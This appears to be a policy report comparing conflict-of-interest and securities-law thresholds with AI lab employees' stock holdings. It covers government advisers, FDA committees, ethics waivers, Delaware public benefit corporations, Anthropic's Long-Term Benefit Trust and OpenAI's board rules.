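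OpenAI's shares do not qualify for the exemption in any amount, and Anthropic's did not qualify until the company listed in November 2026. Before then, an official who owned ten Anthropic shares needed a waiver, which is written permission to take part despite the interest, to work on any particular matter that would directly affect the company. After the listing, the same ten shares were well within the exemption's limit.

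A health researcher with unlisted shares has to disclose them but isn't automatically excluded from the work.

A listing may not make the exemption available to staff who hold options and RSUs, because the regulation's definition of a security includes common and preferred stock, bonds and limited partnership interests, but not employee stock options or RSUs. A former Anthropic employee who joined the government with 100 vested options could buy stock worth about $8,300 at the offer price. Those shares would be below the exemption's $15,000 limit, but the exemption apparently would not apply if the employee kept the options instead of exercising them.

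### Temporary officials and industry representatives

Section 208 covers officers and employees of the executive branch, whether or not they are paid. This includes special government employees, who are temporary or part-time officials, such as many members of advisory committees. According to Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2025), they may serve up to 130 days in any 365 consecutive days and may take pay from private firms for the time they spend on government work.

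Some advisory committee members sit as representatives of a company, an industry or another group. The law does not class them as government employees, so section 208 does not apply to them. The reasoning is that everyone knows whose interests a representative defends. A member who speaks for chip makers can be a representative, but one whom an agency appoints for their own expert judgement should be a special government employee.

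Advisory committee members who are special government employees get one further exemption. They may work on matters that affect a whole class of companies even if they have a job at one of those companies, provided the matter has no special effect on them or their employer. The exemption expressly excludes stock in the employer. A lab employee on such a committee could therefore advise on a general AI safety rule while drawing a $500,000 salary from the lab, but would need a waiver if they also owned $30,000 of the lab's stock. By contrast, the federal rule for health research does not require investigators to disclose stock in the company that receives the grant.

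Lab executives have sat on several US advisory bodies. Anthropic's Jack Clark was a member of the Commerce Department's National AI Advisory Committee. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to its AI Safety and Security Board, along with the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. How section 208 would treat such people depends on the terms of their appointment:

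| | As a representative | As a special government employee on an advisory committee |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, with billions of dollars of Anthropic stock | Section 208 does not apply | Needs a waiver even for general AI rules |
| Altman, with no stake in OpenAI | Section 208 does not apply | Can usually advise on general AI rules, so far as only his OpenAI job is at issue, but needs a waiver for matters specific to OpenAI |

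The agency chooses which kind of seat to offer, so it can avoid the conflict-of-interest law by calling an expert a representative. That label is easy to defend for a chief executive, but it would be harder to defend for a safety researcher whose committee wants to know whether a particular test works. Listeners would take the researcher's answer as a technical opinion and might not think of the researcher's stock.

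### How the FDA screens its advisers

The FDA has a more detailed procedure than most agencies for its advisory committees, which give it expert opinions on drugs, vaccines and medical devices. It published the current version in 2008. Most of the committees' voting members from outside government are special government employees.

Before a meeting, each of these members reports their financial interests in the product under discussion, its maker and its competitors. FDA staff identify the interests that the meeting could directly and predictably affect, then remove any that an exemption covers. They add up the value of the remaining interests held by the member, their spouse and their minor children. If the total is more than $50,000, the agency generally keeps the member out of the meeting, however useful their expertise would be.

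A member whose financial interests total $50,000 or less still has a conflict under section 208 and can take part only with a waiver. The agency has to consider whether it needs that person's expertise. It publishes the type, nature and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver, normally at least 15 days before the meeting. Finally, the agency checks for relationships that could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality, even where section 208 does not apply.

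On a committee reviewing one company's drug, a member whose only interest is $12,000 of the company's listed stock is exempt and can attend. A member with $40,000 of the stock needs a waiver. A member who also has $15,000 of stock in a directly affected competitor holds $55,000 in total and will normally not attend.

In the FDA's rule for clinical trials, the same figure triggers only a disclosure. An investigator with $60,000 of a sponsor's shares can run the trial if the sponsor discloses them, but could not normally sit on the committee that reviews the results.

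Many FDA committees also include a nonvoting industry representative, who does not go through the waiver process and can own any amount of stock. The arrangement lets a committee hear what a company's employee knows while limiting that person's formal influence.

### Waivers and the case of David Sacks

Section 208 allows two kinds of individual waiver. Both require a written decision by the official responsible for the appointment, and the government must release a copy on request, though it may withhold some information.

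The general waiver requires a finding that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. The advisory committee waiver, which is only for special government employees on those committees, requires a finding that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. An adviser with a very large stake could therefore qualify for this second waiver simply because nobody else has the same knowledge.

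The law sets no dollar limit on either waiver. Part 2640 lists factors an official may consider in granting the general waiver, including the dollar value of the interest, its share of the person's total assets, the importance of the person's role in the matter and the sensitivity of the matter.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as an unpaid special government employee. In March 2025 he received two waivers, one for each field. According to *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), a New York Times investigation, the waivers stated that he had sold or was selling most of his assets in both fields. Using the general waiver's phrase, they described his remaining investments as "not so substantial" as to influence his government service.

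Weiss (2025) reports in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings. The White House memo attributed $85 million of that directly to Sacks, according to a passage quoted in Digital Money Box's *Sacks' VC firm sold $200M+ in crypto, stocks before White House role*.

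The cryptocurrency waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. Sacks could therefore help write rules for the whole industry. The quoted words do not cover matters in which a company he had invested in was a party, such as an enforcement case.

According to the waiver, as cited in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, the private holdings in digital-asset companies that Sacks kept were less than 3.8% of his investment assets. Unlike a fixed sum, a percentage grows in dollar terms with a person's wealth. For someone with $1 million of investments, 3.8% is $38,000, while for someone with $500 million it is $19 million, more than 1,000 times the $15,000 exemption.

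A percentage at least accounts for how much a loss would matter to the person. By that measure, many lab employees would have a worse conflict than Sacks, including anyone who, like Daniel Kokotajlo, had most of their family's wealth in lab equity. But the public can learn little from the percentage about how much an official could gain, and $19 million is a lot of money even to someone with $500 million.

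The AI waiver became public in June 2025. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his stakes in companies that build foundation models, such as xAI, and in large cloud companies. These would have been the most obvious conflicts, since decisions about AI chips and state AI laws directly affect such companies. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) lists Amazon, Meta and xAI among the stakes he sold, but found that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments with ties to AI.

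"Ties to AI" is a loose description, because most software start-ups could claim some by 2025. The count doesn't show how much the 400 investments were worth or how much any of them gained from his decisions. Sacks denies that he had a conflict and says he followed the rules. Even if he did, the case shows how much the result depends on who grants the waiver. The White House that had chosen him made that decision, about a month after Trump dismissed the director of the Office of Government Ethics.

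Sacks left the post in early 2026 for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He co-chairs the council, and his firm's investments include the AI coding start-up Replit and the defence contractor Anduril, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a group critical of him. If he serves on the council as a special government employee, section 208 still applies to him, and he could seek the advisory committee waiver as well as the general one.

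### Disclosure, divestment and deferred tax

Senior officials must publish a list of their assets every year. Part 2634 of the ethics regulations (eCFR, 2026) covers investments worth more than $1,000 at the end of the reporting period, and smaller ones that produced more than $200 of income. Thirteen Anthropic shares at the offer price would exceed the $1,000 threshold. The rules also cover stock in private companies and the filer's agreements with a former employer about vested or unvested equity.

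Officials report values in bands rather than exact sums. A holding of $11 million falls in the $5 million to $25 million band, and one of $44 million falls in the $25 million to $50 million band. The top band covers everything above $50 million, so a stake of $60 million looks the same on the form as one of $20 billion.

Many advisory committee members never file a public financial disclosure report. Special government employees who work no more than 60 days a year usually file a confidential report, which lists their assets but not what those assets are worth.

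An agency can order an official to sell a holding that would require recusal from matters central to their duties. The head of a government AI testing centre could hardly avoid every matter that affects Anthropic or OpenAI, so an appointee with a large stake in either company would normally have to sell it before starting work or obtain a waiver.

Selling a stake can produce a large tax bill, which would discourage people from taking government jobs. Congress therefore allows an official to defer the tax if the Office of Government Ethics issues a certificate of divestiture before the sale. The official must put the proceeds into US government securities or an approved diversified fund within 60 days.

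Suppose an official bought Anthropic shares for $1 million and sells them for $10 million. At the top federal rate of 20% on long-term gains, the tax on the $9 million gain would be $1.8 million. With a certificate of divestiture, the official can invest the full $10 million and pay the tax when they sell the new investments.

The deferral covers capital gains but not income taxed as pay, such as the value of a lab employee's RSU when it turns into a share. It also excludes special government employees, so Sacks could not have used it for the assets he sold while he was one.

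For staff at a private lab, finding a buyer may be harder than paying the tax. An OpenAI employee who took a government job between tender offers might have no permitted way to sell, and a certificate would not change that. They could try to arrange a private sale with the company's consent, seek a waiver, or give up the equity.

A lab could also soften the loss by letting a departing employee keep unvested equity, but another federal threshold limits this. It applies when an employer, knowing that someone is being considered for a government job, gives them more than $10,000 outside its established pay or benefits programme. For two years, the official must then normally stay out of matters in which that former employer is a party. A lab that made an exception and let a researcher keep $1 million of unvested RSUs could thus disqualify them from testing its models.

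### Lab staff at the government's testing institutes

Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic when CAISI hired him as its director in April 2026. He started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job.

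Ball did not state an amount, and it is unclear whether Burns gave up shares he owned or lost unvested awards. Burns had been at Anthropic since December 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. If he had a single grant vesting evenly over four years, about two-thirds of it was unvested in April 2026, and he would have lost that part by leaving for any job.

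Burns was removed even though he had given up the stock. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Ties to a former employer can raise doubts about an official's impartiality even after the official has sold all their stock. Ethics rules therefore normally require a new official to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. Burns would probably have needed that authorisation to oversee tests of Anthropic's models.

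Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him as head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor. He left Anthropic's oversight body when he took that post in 2024, according to Financial News (2026).

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, while remaining a senior technical adviser at CAISI. The foundation announced that he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The announcement does not mention any equity of his own.

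Christiano would have a conflict under section 208 even without a personal financial stake. The law treats an organisation's financial interests as an official's own if the official is one of its directors, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. This may also explain why his recusal covers every model evaluation. A bad result for a rival's model could help OpenAI, so recusal from evaluations of OpenAI's models alone might not have been enough.

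The UK's AI Security Institute has also recruited from the labs, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind. The Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to declare any shares they or their close family hold if they could use their official position to benefit those holdings. The code sets no minimum value, and the department decides what the person must do about the shares. Departments normally keep these declarations internal, so outsiders usually can't learn what happened to a recruit's stock.

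### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of experts to advise the AI Office on enforcing the Act. The office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel can formally warn the office that a model poses a serious risk, so its members' judgements could affect the value of a lab.

Each panel member must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. Members must be impartial, take no instructions from anyone when doing the panel's work, and sign a public declaration of interests. The AI Office must set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

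Article 68 does not mention any sum of money. A current Anthropic or OpenAI employee would plainly fail the independence test, whatever their stake. The Act does not settle whether a professor is independent if they left OpenAI years ago and still have $20,000 of its shares, or if they own $2,000 of Alphabet stock. The Commission has to decide such cases without an equivalent of the American $15,000 exemption.

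## Thresholds in securities and company law

US securities law bars Anthropic's auditors from owning any Anthropic shares, but it sets no limit on how much the company's managers and researchers may own. The rules differ because most exist to protect investors, who generally want the people running a company to hold its stock. The main thresholds fall into four groups.

| Trigger | Who it applies to | Threshold | Consequence |
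|---|---|---|---|
| Any interest | A company's auditors | Any direct investment in the company | The audit firm is not independent |
| Any interest | Analysts who publish research on a company | Any financial interest in the company | Disclosure in the research report |
| Dollar amount | Directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their families | A transaction with the company of more than $120,000 | Public disclosure |
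| Dollar amount | Directors of listed companies | Payments of more than $120,000 in a year, besides board fees | The director is not independent |
| Percentage | Any shareholder | More than 5% of a class of voting shares | A public ownership report |
| Percentage | Any shareholder | More than 10% of a class of shares | Public reports of trades |
| Role | Directors and senior officers | None | Public reports of trades |

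### Auditors and analysts

Under Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treats an accounting firm as not independent if anyone on the audit team has a direct investment in the client. Shares, bonds and options all count, including those held by the person's spouse or dependants. If a team member's husband owned one Anthropic share worth $83, the firm would not count as independent when auditing Anthropic.

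The ban also applies to the team's supervisors, partners in the lead auditor's office, and any partner or manager who does at least ten hours of other work for the client. A partner in another office who does no work for Anthropic can own up to 5% of its shares. Before the SEC's *Revision of the Commission’s Auditor Independence Requirements*, adopted in 2000, the ban covered every partner in the firm.

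The rule allows someone who inherits shares in a client up to 30 days to sell them. It also allows a firm with good internal controls to keep its independence if the person in breach did not know about it and the firm corrects it promptly.

The rule is strict partly for the sake of appearances. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualifications of accountants* (2021) says auditors should be independent "both in fact and in appearance". The SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) adds that investors will have less confidence in a company's accounts if they don't believe the auditor is independent. One share would hardly sway an auditor's judgement, but a ban with no minimum means investors don't have to work out how much stock is too much.

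Analysts at banks and brokers may own shares in a company they write about, but they have to tell their readers. Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US brokers under the SEC's supervision, requires a research report to disclose any financial interest, however small, that the analyst or a member of their household has in the company. The rule also bars analysts from trading against their own recommendations and from buying pre-listing shares in companies in the same line of business as those they cover.

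The same rule requires the bank itself to disclose its holding only when it owns at least 1% of a class of the company's common shares. A bank with $5 billion of Anthropic stock would be below that level, while an analyst at the bank who owned one share would have to disclose it. The bank might still have to disclose its holding under a separate provision on material conflicts.

### The $120,000 tests

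Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose transactions of more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and their immediate families. The SEC raised the threshold from $60,000 in 2006. In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on simplifying Regulation S-K, which contains the rule, so the figure may change.

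A family member's job can count as a related-person transaction. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Daniela Amodei's reported holding includes about 264,500 options and RSUs belonging to her spouse. At the offer price they are worth up to $22 million before exercise costs. If the spouse earned them by working for Anthropic, the company would have to disclose that pay for any year in which it exceeded $120,000.

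The rule exempts benefits every shareholder receives in proportion to their shares. If Anthropic paid a dividend of $1 a share, a founder with 240 million shares would receive $240 million, and the company would not have to report this as a related-person transaction. A $130,000 contract between Anthropic and a company the founder owned would normally need disclosure, because the money would go to one shareholder, possibly at the others' expense.

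The second $120,000 test comes from the stock exchanges. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, bars a board from classing a director as independent if the director or a family member received more than $120,000 from the company in any twelve-month period within the past three years. Board fees don't count, and neither does the pay of a relative who works for the company below executive level. Current employees are never independent, and former employees have to wait three years.

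Nasdaq has no equivalent limit on shares. Under its guidance, owning stock does not by itself prevent a director from being independent. An outside director with $500 million of Anthropic stock could therefore count as independent, while a $130,000 consulting fee would disqualify a director who owned no stock. The Amodeis fail the test because they are executives, regardless of how much stock they own.

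Nasdaq also relaxes its requirements for a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic qualifies because its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its board's nominations and governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors.

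### Ownership reports and insiders' trades

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must file a public report. Congress introduced this requirement in 1968 to warn investors and managers that someone might be building up enough shares to take control. A percentage is a sensible trigger for that purpose, but a poor measure of how much money a person has at stake. A holding of $43 million, roughly the average at Anthropic, would be 5% of a company worth $860 million. At Anthropic's listing valuation, 5% is $75 billion, well above any founder's stake.

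The $75 billion figure is approximate because the law counts 5% of a class of voting shares, not 5% of the company. Anthropic has two main classes of shares with a claim on its profits. Class A shares have votes and trade on Nasdaq, while Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, normally have no votes. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon and Google hold Class N shares equal to 14.6% and 13.4% of the outstanding stock. Anthropic's charitable fund holds another 846.8 million Class N shares. Subtracting these holdings from the roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding leaves at most 8.8 billion Class A shares.

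On that estimate, 5% of Class A is about 440 million shares, worth about $37 billion at the offer price. Each founder has a little under 3%. Amazon's stake is worth more than $160 billion but apparently does not trigger a 5% report, because its shares are non-voting.

Beneficial ownership, the legal concept behind these reports, includes shares that someone can acquire within 60 days, such as through options they can already exercise, and shares that they can vote but don't own. Lichtenberg found that the 245 million shares listed for Dario Amodei include 4.6 million in donor-advised funds. Amodei votes those shares, worth about $380 million at the offer price, but will never receive the money.

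Directors and senior officers must report their trades whatever percentage they own, and so must anyone who holds more than 10% of a class of shares. The reports are public and are normally due within two business days of the trade. If any of these people buy and sell shares within six months, the company can claim the profit.

Gerut found that the Amodeis are the only founders whom Anthropic counts as executive officers. The other five lead its work on computing, science, model architecture, interpretability and policy research, but may not have to report their trades. That could change if the law treated the seven founders as a group. Together they held about 1.69 billion shares before selling a few in the offering. That is about 19% of Class A on the estimate above, which would put the group over the 5% and 10% thresholds. The founders already act together through a company that votes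 a special founders' share, but it is less clear that this makes them a group for their ordinary shares.

The ban on insider trading covers everyone at the company, with no minimum holding. A researcher who knows that an unreleased model has failed an important safety test generally cannot sell even one share before the news is public, if the news would matter to investors. The ban stops the researcher from trading on the result but does not remove the incentive to report a better one.

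### How the founders' stakes became public

Anthropic's October filing disclosed the holdings of all seven founders, even though none appears to reach 5%. The Amodeis' holdings were included because a prospectus must list the holdings of every director and each of the highest-paid executive officers.

The other five are neither directors nor executive officers. Their holdings were most likely disclosed under a separate requirement, Item 507 of Regulation S-K, which requires a prospectus to name the existing shareholders who are selling in the offering and state how much they own. Lichtenberg reports that the filing listed all seven founders as sellers. If the five had kept all their shares, Anthropic might not have had to publish what they owned, although their control of the special founders' share could have been another reason to include them.

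A large stake can easily stay private. Benjamin Mann, for example, has been at Anthropic since it was founded, and the filing describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder", but he is not in the ownership table, so the public does not know what he holds. Ordinary staff aren't listed either, including the several hundred who probably have more than $100 million each.

### Why investors want staff to own stock

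Investors worry that managers will serve themselves at the company's expense, for example by overpaying themselves or avoiding work. Owning stock reduces that problem because managers then lose money when other shareholders do. Many listed companies require their chief executives to hold shares worth several times their salaries.

Investors encourage chief executives to own stock in their companies, but securities law forbids auditors from owning stock in the companies they audit. This is because investors rely on an auditor to contradict management when the accounts are wrong, and an auditor who owned stock could lose a lot of money by reporting bad news.

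Safety staff at an AI lab are employees, but part of their job resembles an audit. They may have to report that a model is dangerous when the company would rather release it. Owning stock gives them the same interest as other shareholders, which helps the public only when what is good for shareholders is also good for everyone else.

Shareholders' interests and the public's often coincide, since a serious accident could ruin a lab. But a shareholder can't lose more than the value of the shares. Suppose releasing a model now has a 99% chance of raising the share price by 10% and a 1% chance of causing an accident that destroys the company. An employee with $43 million of stock would either gain $4.3 million or lose the full $43 million, for an average gain of about $3.8 million, regardless of how many people the accident would harm.

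### Directors of public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

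A director who owns stock has a personal interest in one side of that balance. Under Section 365, however, owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision unless it would do so at an ordinary company. For example, a merger might create such a conflict if it paid more for the directors' class of shares than for everyone else's.

Suppose Anthropic's board is deciding whether to delay a model, and a delay would cut the share price by 10%. Each of the Amodeis would lose about $2 billion. Under section 365, their stock alone would not disqualify them from voting, and they would keep the usual legal protection for directors whose decisions are informed, disinterested and not wholly unreasonable.

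Without this provision, almost any director with shares would have a conflict whenever the board weighed profit against the public purpose, which at an AI lab could be every major decision. Delaware chose to treat ordinary shareholding as harmless rather than require directors to sell their stock or leave these votes to colleagues who had none. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 article by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped Anthropic design the trust, reports that the company's founders believe safety and commercial success "go hand in hand". To the extent that this is true, the founders' stock creates little conflict with the public purpose, and the law's assumption does little harm.

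Another section of the same law lets shareholders sue to enforce the balance if they hold at least 2% of the company or, where the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the offer price, reaching $2 million takes 24,097 Anthropic shares. Many employees could reach this threshold, alone or with colleagues, once enough of their stock had vested.

### When an interest is material to the person

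When a director stands to gain something that other shareholders do not, Delaware courts usually ask whether the benefit was large enough to matter to that particular director, rather than applying a dollar threshold. In *Cinerama v. Technicolor* (1995), the state's supreme court approved a test based on the actual director rather than a hypothetical reasonable person. One director stood to receive a $150,000 finder's fee if the company was sold, and the trial judge found that this was material to him. The courts still upheld the sale because he had not controlled or manipulated the rest of the board.

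A test like this takes account of wealth, which a fixed threshold cannot do. A $150,000 fee might matter a great deal to an engineer with modest savings but very little to an Anthropic founder. However, the test is slow and intrusive, because a court may need evidence of the director's finances and usually examines them only after the decision.

In March 2025 Delaware amended section 144 of its corporation law, which covers transactions between a company and its directors, officers or controlling shareholders. The section now defines a director's material interest as a benefit that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The definition excludes benefits that go to the company or to shareholders generally, so a rise in the share price does not count, however much stock the director owns.

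Under the amendments, a director of a listed company is also presumed disinterested if the board finds that the director meets the exchange's independence tests and the director is not a party to the transaction. A shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome this presumption. Nasdaq does not treat owning stock as a bar to independence, so a director with a very large holding can qualify for the presumption.

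Section 144 mainly concerns deals such as a contract with a director's other company. A decision to release a model would not normally fall under it.

### Anthropic's trust and its limits

Anthropic has gone further than the law requires by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust's arrangements aim to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest in Anthropic". The trust holds one Class T share, which has no claim on profits but elects four of the seven directors.

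Four of the trust's five seats were filled at the time of the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

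Outsiders cannot tell from the phrase "financially disinterested" exactly what a trustee may own. For example, it is unclear whether a trustee could hold shares in Amazon or Google, which together own more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock.

The trust's influence on safety decisions is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees choose directors, the directors supervise executives, and the executives decide whether to release a model. The directors and executives don't have to be financially disinterested.

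Two other classes of share limit the trust. A company owned by the seven founders holds the only Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The share also elects the three directors the trust does not choose. Any four of the seven founders can decide how it votes (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

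The second is Class E, which Anthropic created for employees other than the founders. According to Anthropic's registration statement, it carries votes only on "certain limited matters" and has no economic rights. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

If that reading is right, the people who can overrule the disinterested trustees are among those with the most money at stake. Class E and Class F shares are worth nothing on their own, but the founders and staff who vote them also have large equity stakes. They might well use the power to protect Anthropic's mission from a bad set of trustees, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether they were doing that or protecting the share price.

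Morley and his co-authors describe how the original design let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" for investors. One version of the charter set this supermajority at 85% of the votes, excluding the trust's own, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. By October 2026 the charter contained no such override, as the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The writer inferred that any remaining mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not then public.

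The founders also have a small role in appointing trustees. Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the committee on which Daniela Amodei sits before they appoint someone. The committee can comment on a candidate, but the trustees decide.

### OpenAI's rule for directors with stakes

When OpenAI set up its profit-making partnership in 2019, its nonprofit board adopted a rule that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. The rule also barred directors with a stake from voting on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including decisions about payments to investors and employees.

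The rule had no dollar threshold, so a director with a very small stake faced the same restriction as Greg Brockman. Brockman could sit on the board, as he did until November 2023, but had to leave those votes to directors without stakes. The rule resembled the criminal law on federal officials' conflicts of interest more than anything in securities law, but it was OpenAI's own policy, and outsiders had no obvious way to enforce it.

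It also depended on deciding which votes involved a conflict. A vote on paying investors obviously did, but a board might treat releasing a model as a routine product matter on which everyone could vote, even though the release could affect the value of every stake in the partnership.

The October 2025 restructuring turned the partnership's profit-sharing interests into ordinary stock, and it is unclear how far the 2019 rule still applies. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the operating company and appoints and can remove its directors. It also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model.

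Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose the restructuring if, among other conditions, the operating company's directors considered only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. As written, this is stricter than section 365, which requires directors to weigh those interests. But outsiders can't check whether a director was thinking about money the way they can check whether the director owned stock or left the room for a vote.

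The foundation has its own financial interest, the 26% stake it held after the restructuring. Directors with no OpenAI stock still oversee a charity whose budget depends on the share price. They don't gain personally, but they may find it harder to approve a costly delay that would leave less money for the foundation's charitable work.

### Independence of AI auditors

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. The SEC's strict independence rule for auditors applies to accountants who examine financial statements. It does not apply to a firm just because it checks an AI lab's safety controls, even if the firm is called an auditor.

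It is unclear whether the agreement itself limits what these auditors may own. The government plans to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027, but they are for the companies' internal controls, which need not cover the auditors' finances.

The gap could matter because people who know how to test frontier models have often worked at a frontier lab. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, leaves her lab for a safety-auditing firm and keeps 7,500 shares worth $50 each. If she audited the lab's accounts, the SEC's rule would require her to sell all $375,000 of stock before she started. As a safety auditor, she could keep it unless her firm, her client or the new standards forbade it.

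The SEC's rule would incidentally cover some safety audits. If the accounting firm that audits a lab's financial statements also did its safety audit, any partner or manager who spent ten or more hours on the safety work could not own the lab's stock. The rule would not impose this ban on a specialist safety firm doing the same work.

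## How staff stakes compare with the thresholds

The median stake at Anthropic, about $10 million, is 2,000 times the amount of listed stock that a health researcher on a federal grant can own without disclosing it. The mean, which EconoTimes put at $43.9 million at the offer price, is about 8,800 times that amount. Most of the rules don't apply to lab staff in their ordinary jobs, so the table shows who each rule covers and how many times larger the stakes are than its threshold.

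| Rule | Trigger | Whom it binds | Anthropic median ($10 million) | Anthropic mean ($43.9 million) | Average OpenAI seller ($11 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public asset reports | Over $1,000 | Senior federal officials | 10,000 | 43,900 | 11,000 |
| Health research | Over $5,000 | Investigators on Public Health Service grants | 2,000 | 8,780 | 2,200 |
| NSF research | Over $10,000 | Investigators on NSF grants | 1,000 | 4,390 | 1,100 |
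| Section 208, company is a party | Over $15,000 | Federal officials | 667 | 2,927 | 733 |
| Section 208, rule for a whole class | Over $25,000 in one company | Federal officials | 400 | 1,756 | 440 |
| FDA clinical trials | Over $50,000 | Companies reporting on outside investigators | 200 | 878 | 220 |
| FDA advisory committees | Over $50,000 | Committee members | 200 | 878 | 220 |
| Related-person transactions | Over $120,000 | Listed companies, for deals with insiders | 83 | 366 | 92 |
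| 5% ownership report | About $37 billion of Anthropic's Class A shares | Any large shareholder | 1/3,700 | 1/840 | – |
| Auditor independence | Any amount | A company's auditors | – | – | – |

The median comes from Hill's estimate, which Cameron reports. The OpenAI column shows only rough scale, because the sellers had already turned that $11 million into cash and nobody has published how much stock they kept. OpenAI is also unlisted, so any amount of its stock counts under the health rule and section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law. That leaves no dollar threshold to divide the stake by.

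At $83 a share, 61 Anthropic shares are worth more than $5,000, 181 more than $15,000 and 603 more than $50,000. The average employee has about 528,000 options and RSUs. Someone who gave away 99.9% of that would still have about $44,000 of stock. A federal official with that much stock would need a waiver to help write a safety rule for frontier developers.

OpenAI's reported average stock pay for 2025, $1.5 million, comes to about $4,100 a day. At that rate, it passes the thresholds of $5,000 in under two days, $15,000 in four days and $50,000 in under two weeks.

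Senior staff have stakes further above the thresholds. Several hundred Anthropic employees probably have a $100 million stake, which is 20,000 times a $5,000 threshold. A founder's $19.9 billion stake is about 4 million times that threshold.

A lower share price would reduce the ratios, though perhaps by less than press reports suggest. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close to nearer $1 trillion. A fall that steep would cut the mean stake to about $29 million, which is still 5,800 times $5,000. But by 24 November the share price had dropped only 16% from the first close, so the two valuations probably count different sets of shares. The price would have to drop to a few cents for the mean stake to fall to $5,000.

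### One employee in five roles

Tomas, a hypothetical researcher, owns 120,500 vested Anthropic shares, worth $10 million at the offer price. His legal obligations depend on his job.

As a researcher at Anthropic, he tests new models for dangerous abilities. None of the rules in the table makes him disclose his stock or step aside. If a federal health grant to Anthropic paid for his work, the own-employer exclusion would cover the whole $10 million. On an ordinary NSF grant he would apparently have to report the stock, but only to Anthropic. The ban on insider trading does apply to him.

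Suppose he moves to a university, keeps the shares and wins a health grant to compare the medical advice of several chatbots. He must now tell the university about the shares. If a university official decides that they could significantly affect the study, the university has to manage the conflict and report it. It might make him sell the shares, or let him continue while an independent monitor checks his analysis.

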